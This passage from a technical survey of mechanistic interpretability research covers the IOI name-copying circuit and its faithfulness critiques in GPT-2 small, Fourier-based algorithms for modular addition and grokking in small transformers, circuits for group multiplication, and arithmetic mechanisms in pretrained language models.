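The head's weights are also consistent with this explanation. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's QK circuit scores that same token highest of all possible matches.

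Their most demanding test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From what the head wrote about each of those, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then computed

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

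Each $D$ is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the normal ones. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is for the stripped-down head, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is for the head with its direct effect mean-ablated. The score was 76.9%, or 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most. This is much better evidence about a single component than most circuit studies offer, because it covers ordinary text and tests a specific rule. But the rule doesn't specify exactly when the head will act or how strongly, and the score covers only the head's direct effect on the output.

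Copy suppression explains the negative name movers. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so copy suppression weakens that prediction, though not enough to change the answer. Anyone who studied head 10.7 only on this task would think it was making a mistake.

The account also explains some of the self-repair. Ablating the name movers removes the strong prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are ablated. It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to, because most of them reacted in much the same way after McDougall and colleagues had removed the direction that represents predicting "Mary".

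### How well the circuit fits the model

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the whole circuit. To test one of them, faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit with half as many heads scored better on faithfulness. It has 13 heads, none of them negative or backup heads, and its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's.

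They added completeness for this reason. It requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to degrade in the same way when one removes the same set of heads $K$ from both:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is the set of name movers, the full model still does the task and the 13-head circuit doesn't, which shows that the circuit is missing the backup heads. The 26-head circuit did well when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst possible sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). The simpler circuit did about as badly. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for them.

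The minimality test checks whether the circuit needs every head. Every head passed, but the bar was low. A head passed if, with some set of other heads already removed, removing it too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value.

The 87% figure also depends heavily on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit under other reasonable methods. The circuit is defined by connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which matches its definition more closely, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores.

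The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two ratios gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score by averaging the ratios. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

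Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with zeros removes it. This seems right, so two circuits' scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same method. The argument casts less doubt on the roles assigned to individual heads, because the evidence for those roles comes mainly from attention patterns, copying tests and the experiments with altered sentences.

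Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- No connection in the circuit should matter as little as a randomly added one.

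The IOI circuit failed all three tests, and removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on faithfulness. An induction circuit from a small model passed two, and circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed all three. So it is possible to pass the tests, though perhaps no circuit found in a model trained on ordinary text can. The IOI circuit did much better in looser tests. It was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The circuit therefore has real structure, but which connections to include in it is partly a matter of choice.

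### When "Mary" also appears twice

Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. It should fail if someone inserts "Mary was happy" after "store", because both names then appear twice. They used their circuit to predict that the model would make more errors on such sentences, and in their version it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" instead of "Mary" did not cause this problem. They admit that one could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

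The model still gets most of them right, however, which the simple algorithm can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on sentences like these and measured the logit difference:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
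| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it is supposed to explain because of the mean ablation used to test it. In that circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate-token heads, because no other path mattered on the original prompts. Mean ablation therefore blocks the signal that "Mary" is also a duplicate, so the circuit always suppresses "John", which leads it to the right answer.

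Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts. The model used the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for a third. These circuits recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference. Nainani and colleagues count this as surprisingly good generalisation. The heads do generalise, but the result comes close to refuting the algorithm, because the model somehow weighs one duplicate against another instead of simply discarding duplicates. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appeared first.

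### The same heads on another task, and the same task in other models

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether tasks share circuit components in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. They first found the same kinds of heads doing the name task as in GPT-2 small. One difference was that the negative head attended only to the second "John", which helped the model reach the right answer.

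They then gave the model a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as in the name task. Duplicate-token and induction heads matched the two mentions of "pencil", and the mover heads copied a colour. The main difference was in the middle of the circuit, where the S-inhibition heads, which direct attention away from certain tokens, were replaced by heads that directed the mover heads to the object the question was about.

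GPT-2 medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This was only a proof of concept, but it used an account of one task to predict how to repair performance on another, and such a prediction is less likely to succeed by accident than a circuit is to get a high faithfulness score.

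Evidence from other models is more mixed. The title of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) states the optimistic view. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that in six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, changing a small subspace of the model's internal vectors reverses its choice of name. This suggests that the models share a similar representation, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of heads produce it.

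*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) instead looks for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the task. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough to reach a threshold of 0.9 on the paper's score, while no pair of heads scores above 0.466. In five copies of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting points, two or three heads were enough at a slightly higher threshold. The count fell from 26 heads to three because the question changed, so a circuit's size, like its faithfulness, is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

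Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of self-repair in models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, used it as an outside check because other researchers had already established what each head does.

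## Modular addition in small trained transformers

GPT-2 small learned to copy names by training on ordinary text, so nobody knew in advance which algorithm to look for. Researchers can make the search easier by training a small network on a task with a known mathematical structure. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a limit, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In general, $(a+b) \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$.

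In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo $p = 113$. They found a formula for what the network computes and checked that the network still worked when they replaced parts of it with the formula. Nobody has explained the name-copying circuit in this much detail. Later researchers found that similar networks can use a different method, and proposed conflicting explanations of how networks perform closely related tasks.

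### Grokking

The network takes three tokens as input, $a$, $b$ and "=", and outputs its answer at the "=". Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network had memorised the training pairs by about 1,400 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this late jump from memorising to generalising in *Grokking*, and found that networks need more training to generalise when the training set is smaller.

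The jump depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks never generalised. With enough training data, the losses on training and test pairs fell together.

Grokking also occurs outside modular addition. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked it to the size of a network's weights. They induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression. Grokking is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network has learned.

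### Adding numbers as angles

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent $a$ by the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way. These are Fourier features.
2. Combine them with the angle-addition identities. If $\alpha$ is the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ is the angle $w_k b$, then $\alpha + \beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$, and

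$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

and add up the scores over a few frequencies.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest possible score. The third step is also easy for a network, because once it has computed the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, the weights leading to the logits only have to multiply them by fixed numbers for each $c$.

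For example, if $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. With $k = 1$, the coordinates of 5 are about (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are about (−0.90, −0.43). The second step gives about (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2. Reducing 9 to 2 takes no separate step, because both numbers lie at the same point on the circle.

| Candidate | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
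| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. With three, it scores 3.5 higher than every wrong answer, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. The wrong answers all have exactly the same score because 1, 2 and 3 are all the distinct frequencies for $p = 7$ (frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosines).

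For $p = 113$ there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k = 14$, a candidate answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at $k = 35$ it scores −0.990. A candidate off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but its score at $k = 52$ is clearly negative.

### Testing the formula against the network

Nearly everything in the network repeated at regular intervals as $a$ and $b$ changed, which was the first clue to how it did the addition. The embeddings had substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

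The second step of the algorithm multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. An attention head can do this because its output is an attention weight times some content. Each head's attention to $a$ was approximately one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$, a formula that explained 98–99% of the variance. Two of the four heads multiplied this weight by content at the same frequency, which produces the products in the identities. The other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

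In the MLP layer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula built from sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

To check that the network relies on the parts that fit, Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss on the task:

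| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing what the formula doesn't capture slightly improves the network's performance, which suggests that the removed part is noise. These tests are more demanding than the faithfulness tests of the name-copying circuit, because the researchers had to supply some of the network's internal values themselves.

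Nanda and colleagues call the network fully reverse-engineered, which is slightly too strong. The formula fits 79 of the neurons less well. For the others, it describes their output but doesn't explain how neurons that only set negative inputs to zero can produce products of waves. These gaps matter more to researchers who want to use a model's mechanism to prove how well it performs.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, and shows by changing the weights that the frequencies matter for accuracy. Researchers have also found Fourier features in language models trained on ordinary text. The theory is less complete. *Fourier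 Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which extends the task to sums of up to five numbers, concludes that it is still difficult to fully understand how transformers do modular addition.

### What changes before test accuracy does

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could use two measures to look for it during training, before it affected test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it shows how well the Fourier algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network would do with memorised answers alone.

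| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase of training, the network memorises the training pairs. In the second, it gradually builds the Fourier circuit, while its test loss barely changes. It generalises only in the third, when it loses the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this shift to weight decay, because the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights. The total size of the weights did fall during the second phase, and it dropped sharply in the third.

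This is a good example of how explaining a finished network can reveal something new about its training. The measures are less useful for warning of future jumps, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that checks all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, but it still requires knowing that the network will use a Fourier algorithm. The measures also don't predict when the jump will happen.

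### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and asked what a network does when its attention heads can't multiply. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with $p = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same fixed attention. Both learned to place numbers on circles.

With fixed attention, the heads can only add the two embeddings. Their midpoint is

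$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

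A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, since the first cosine may be negative. The MLP layer deals with this by taking absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that zero out negative inputs. It also has to double the angle from $w_k(a+b)/2$ to $w_k(a+b)$, and can do so because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two algorithms then give slightly different scores:

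$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the example with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the pairs (1, 1), (5, 4) and (6, 3) all sum to 2 modulo 7. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for each pair, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. The pizza algorithm is weakest when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

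Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended heavily on $a-b$, as expected from the pizza algorithm, but in the ordinary network it didn't. Unlike the clock, the pizza also makes the logits respond in almost the same way to small changes in either embedding. The average similarity of these responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

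With only one circle kept, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. An incorrect formula can therefore explain three quarters of the variance in a network's logits, so a high percentage is weak evidence for a formula unless it is compared with a rival's. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. Several circles help because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

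Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. As attention strength increased across networks, the learned algorithm changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks may have used both algorithms at once, on different circles.

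These two algorithms don't cover every case. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict test. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the group left most of these unexplained.

### Multiplication and permutations

Changing the operation also tests the Fourier account. Multiplication modulo $p$ at first looked different from addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, and offered no full interpretation of them.

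*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that this result came from analysing the network with the numbers in the wrong order. When $p$ is prime, every nonzero number mod $p$ is a power of one fixed number. For $p = 7$, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives $3^5$, or 5, the same as 12 mod 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the embeddings again have only a few frequencies, and the neurons group neatly by frequency. The network multiplies by doing the same kind of addition on the exponents.

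Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a much broader generalisation. Addition modulo $p$ is a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every combination can be undone. Another group is the set of 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five items, where the order in which one combines them matters.

Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute

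$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by the angle $w_k a$ and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

They tested this on a network with one hidden layer trained on permutations of five items. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. One was "sign", which records whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the other was "standard", which uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for $ab$ increased the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the loss from random guessing.

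Chughtai and colleagues reported the same algorithm in MLPs and transformers across seven groups. But 50 networks trained on permutations of five items learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but that one can't predict which solution a given network will learn.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated this setup for permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. The value was the same for every permutation in a coset, which is a set of permutations that share some property, such as putting item 3 first.

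The simplest case is determining whether the combination of two permutations is even or odd. A neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. If both are even or both are odd, their combination is even, and the inputs cancel, so the neuron stays off. If the first is even and the second odd, the inputs add to 2 and the neuron fires. In the opposite case they add to −2, which the neuron outputs as zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect it.

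Other neurons similarly fire only when a particular item is not in a particular position. With five items and five positions, there are 25 such facts, which together identify every permutation. On this account, the network checks properties of the answer without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues also used causal experiments to test the properties of their proposed circuit.

Much of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both explanations. Any function that depends only on which item is in a given position is a combination of entries from the standard matrices, plus a constant. A network that checks positions would therefore have embeddings and logits that closely match the standard representation, and removing the matching part would break the network. However, each neuron takes only a small number of distinct values, which supports the coset explanation because matrix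 multiplication gives no obvious reason to expect this.

Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning about confidence in interpretability, since two groups had studied the same small model on a well-understood task. The warning seems justified, because both groups supported their explanations with ablations, which showed that certain information was necessary but couldn't show how the network computed it.

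### One template for several circuits

Cosets don't immediately explain modular addition with a prime modulus $p$, because the only proper subgroup of the integers mod $p$ is the one containing only zero. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the coset explanation to this case with "approximate cosets".

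The analysis starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is called a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number on both. This works because 91 is 7 times 13, so it doesn't carry over directly to a prime modulus, which has no such factors.

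A wave can do something similar without factors. In the table for $p = 7$, the candidates with positive scores at $k = 1$ are 1, 2 and 3. At $k = 3$ they are 0, 2 and 4, which are neighbours going round the circle in steps of 5. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and prove that a neuron whose inputs are simple waves fires on one that contains the right answer. This helps explain how neurons that only zero out negative inputs can compute something about the sum.

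They also derive how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random and gives each equal weight, the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For modulus $p = 113$, six frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the margin exceeds one tenth of the top score. This is close to the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues observed. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and MLPs as they increased $p$.

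McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a wide range of settings. In later transformer layers, the fit needed waves in $a+b$ as well as simple waves in $a$ and $b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. The researchers had expected networks to learn the exact theorem in such cases, but many used only one suitable frequency alongside others that didn't divide the modulus.

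The shared template convincingly describes what the neurons have in common, and its prediction about the number of frequencies held up. But it is less specific than the algorithms it unites. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the earlier distinction as one between clocks, whose attention uses multiplication to produce the point at the summed angle, and pizzas, whose attention just adds the two embeddings. McCracken and colleagues treat this as a difference in implementation, but predicting which sums a network with one circle will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza.

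The link to permutations is less well supported. McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found, and propose that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate cosets, but they didn't test the many groups between modular addition and full sets of permutations. They also found, but can't explain, that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, while those with an added embedding or second layer learn only a handful.

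## Addition in open pretrained language models

Unlike a one-layer network trained only on modular addition, a language model learns to add from ordinary text, where sums are mixed in with everything else people write. It therefore isn't obvious that the model runs an algorithm when it adds. It could have memorised many answers, or it could combine rough rules that usually give the right one.

Researchers have mostly studied addition in open models such as GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, whose weights anyone can download. They largely agree on where in the model the addition happens, but disagree on how the model does it. One group describes a large collection of simple rules, and another describes a version of the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks.

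### Where the answer first appears

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) worked mainly on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", each preceded by two solved examples. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a single token position with the layer's output at that position from a run with different numbers.

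The first MLP layer had a large effect at the two numbers. The only other large effects were at the last token of the prompt, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the numbers to the last token, where MLP layers turn them into an answer.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues compared questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component's output between two such questions should have an effect if the component carries the numbers, but not if it carries the answer. When the two questions had different answers, the later half of the MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers in GPT-J, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the answers matched, their share fell to 4.4%. The attention layers showed no such change. Results were similar in three other models.

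These MLP layers contribute more to arithmetic than to other tasks, even when the other task's answer is also a number. Their share was only 8.7% when GPT-J had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. Training can also make the layers more important. After Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on problems with three numbers, it reached about 40% accuracy on such problems, and the layers' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

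The comparison of matching answers is a simple control that makes the evidence about location convincing, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer gets 32 from 25 and 7.

### A circuit for "greater than"

GPT-2 small is bad at arithmetic, so Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested it on an easier task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. On average, it gave the valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than the invalid ones.

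Path patching, using corrupted sentences in which the first year ended in 01, identified a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above 32, layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, and layer 8 mainly provides input to the other three. The difference was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original, when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted sentence, but it fell to −36.6 when only the circuit received it.

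No single neuron can perform this task, because a neuron's activity only scales a fixed output. A neuron can raise the logits of one set of years by more or less, but it can't move the boundary from 32 to 47. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons in layer 10 boost different years under different conditions, and that their summed outputs approximate "greater than".

The circuit also works in other sentences. With the rest of the model ablated, it recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17". But GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years. These errors are good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism and that this mechanism is not a general ability to compare numbers.

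The internal vectors for the start years lie in numerical order along a curve, but this ordering does not seem to explain the comparison, because removing the directions that contain the curve changed little. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear probe could find in the heads' output only reduced the difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the MLP layers compute the comparison or look up memorised answers, and suggest that they do something in between.

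### Thousands of neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about all four arithmetic operations. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, in which every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The circuit has the same structure as the one Stolfo and colleagues described. For addition, six attention heads and the MLP layers gave a faithfulness score of 0.97, while multiplication needed 20 heads and reached 0.90. The score uses the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit, so a circuit can score well while giving a wrong answer a slightly higher logit. A linear probe could read the answer at the last token from about layer 16 onwards.

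Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the later half of the model. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score, although the important neurons differed a good deal between operations. Plotting each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt often revealed a simple rule, which they call a heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
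|---|---|---|
| Range | A number in the prompt, or the answer, lies in an interval | The difference is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | The digits match a template | The sum ends in 64 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four numbers (division only) | The quotient is 4, 5 or 7 |

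Some neurons respond to both numbers and raise the logits of suitable answers directly. Others respond to only one number and often write information for later layers to use.

The sum 26 + 68 = 94 illustrates how weak rules can combine. Suppose that four neurons are active for this prompt, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule:

| Candidate | From 80 to 110 | Even | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Tens digit is 9 | Total |
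|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 104 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of these candidates, only 94 satisfies all four rules, though no rule identifies it on its own. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute with unequal strengths, and their rules are imperfect.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if at least 60% of the prompts that fit the heuristic were also among those that activated the neuron most. This test is fairly loose because a neuron could match any of hundreds of intervals, remainders and digit patterns, so the ablations are stronger evidence.

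In one experiment, the researchers set all the neurons of a single heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. In another, they used the heuristics to predict which neurons a particular prompt would need, and removed only those. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't fit the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second experiment is stronger because it tests whether the heuristics can predict which neurons matter for a given sum.

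Their explanation of the model's errors is weaker. They first guessed that the model fails on prompts with too few suitable neurons, but when they compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly, the second group had more suitable neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower when the model was wrong. This comes close to restating the error, since a model answers wrongly when some other logit is higher. It doesn't explain why the neurons contribute less on those prompts or predict which wrong answer the model will give.

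Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics through Pythia's training and found that they developed gradually, whereas induction heads and the modular addition circuit had seemed to take effect suddenly. But the first snapshot of Pythia they examined came after 23,000 training steps, when the model could already do some arithmetic, so they could not have seen a sudden change before then.

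### Numbers on a helix

Several of these rules are periodic. For example, every second number is even, and every tenth number ends in 4. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found that Fourier features were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on sums. They also found preliminary signs of similar features in larger models that had not been fine-tuned. Nikankin and colleagues accept this result but consider it only part of a more complicated mechanism.

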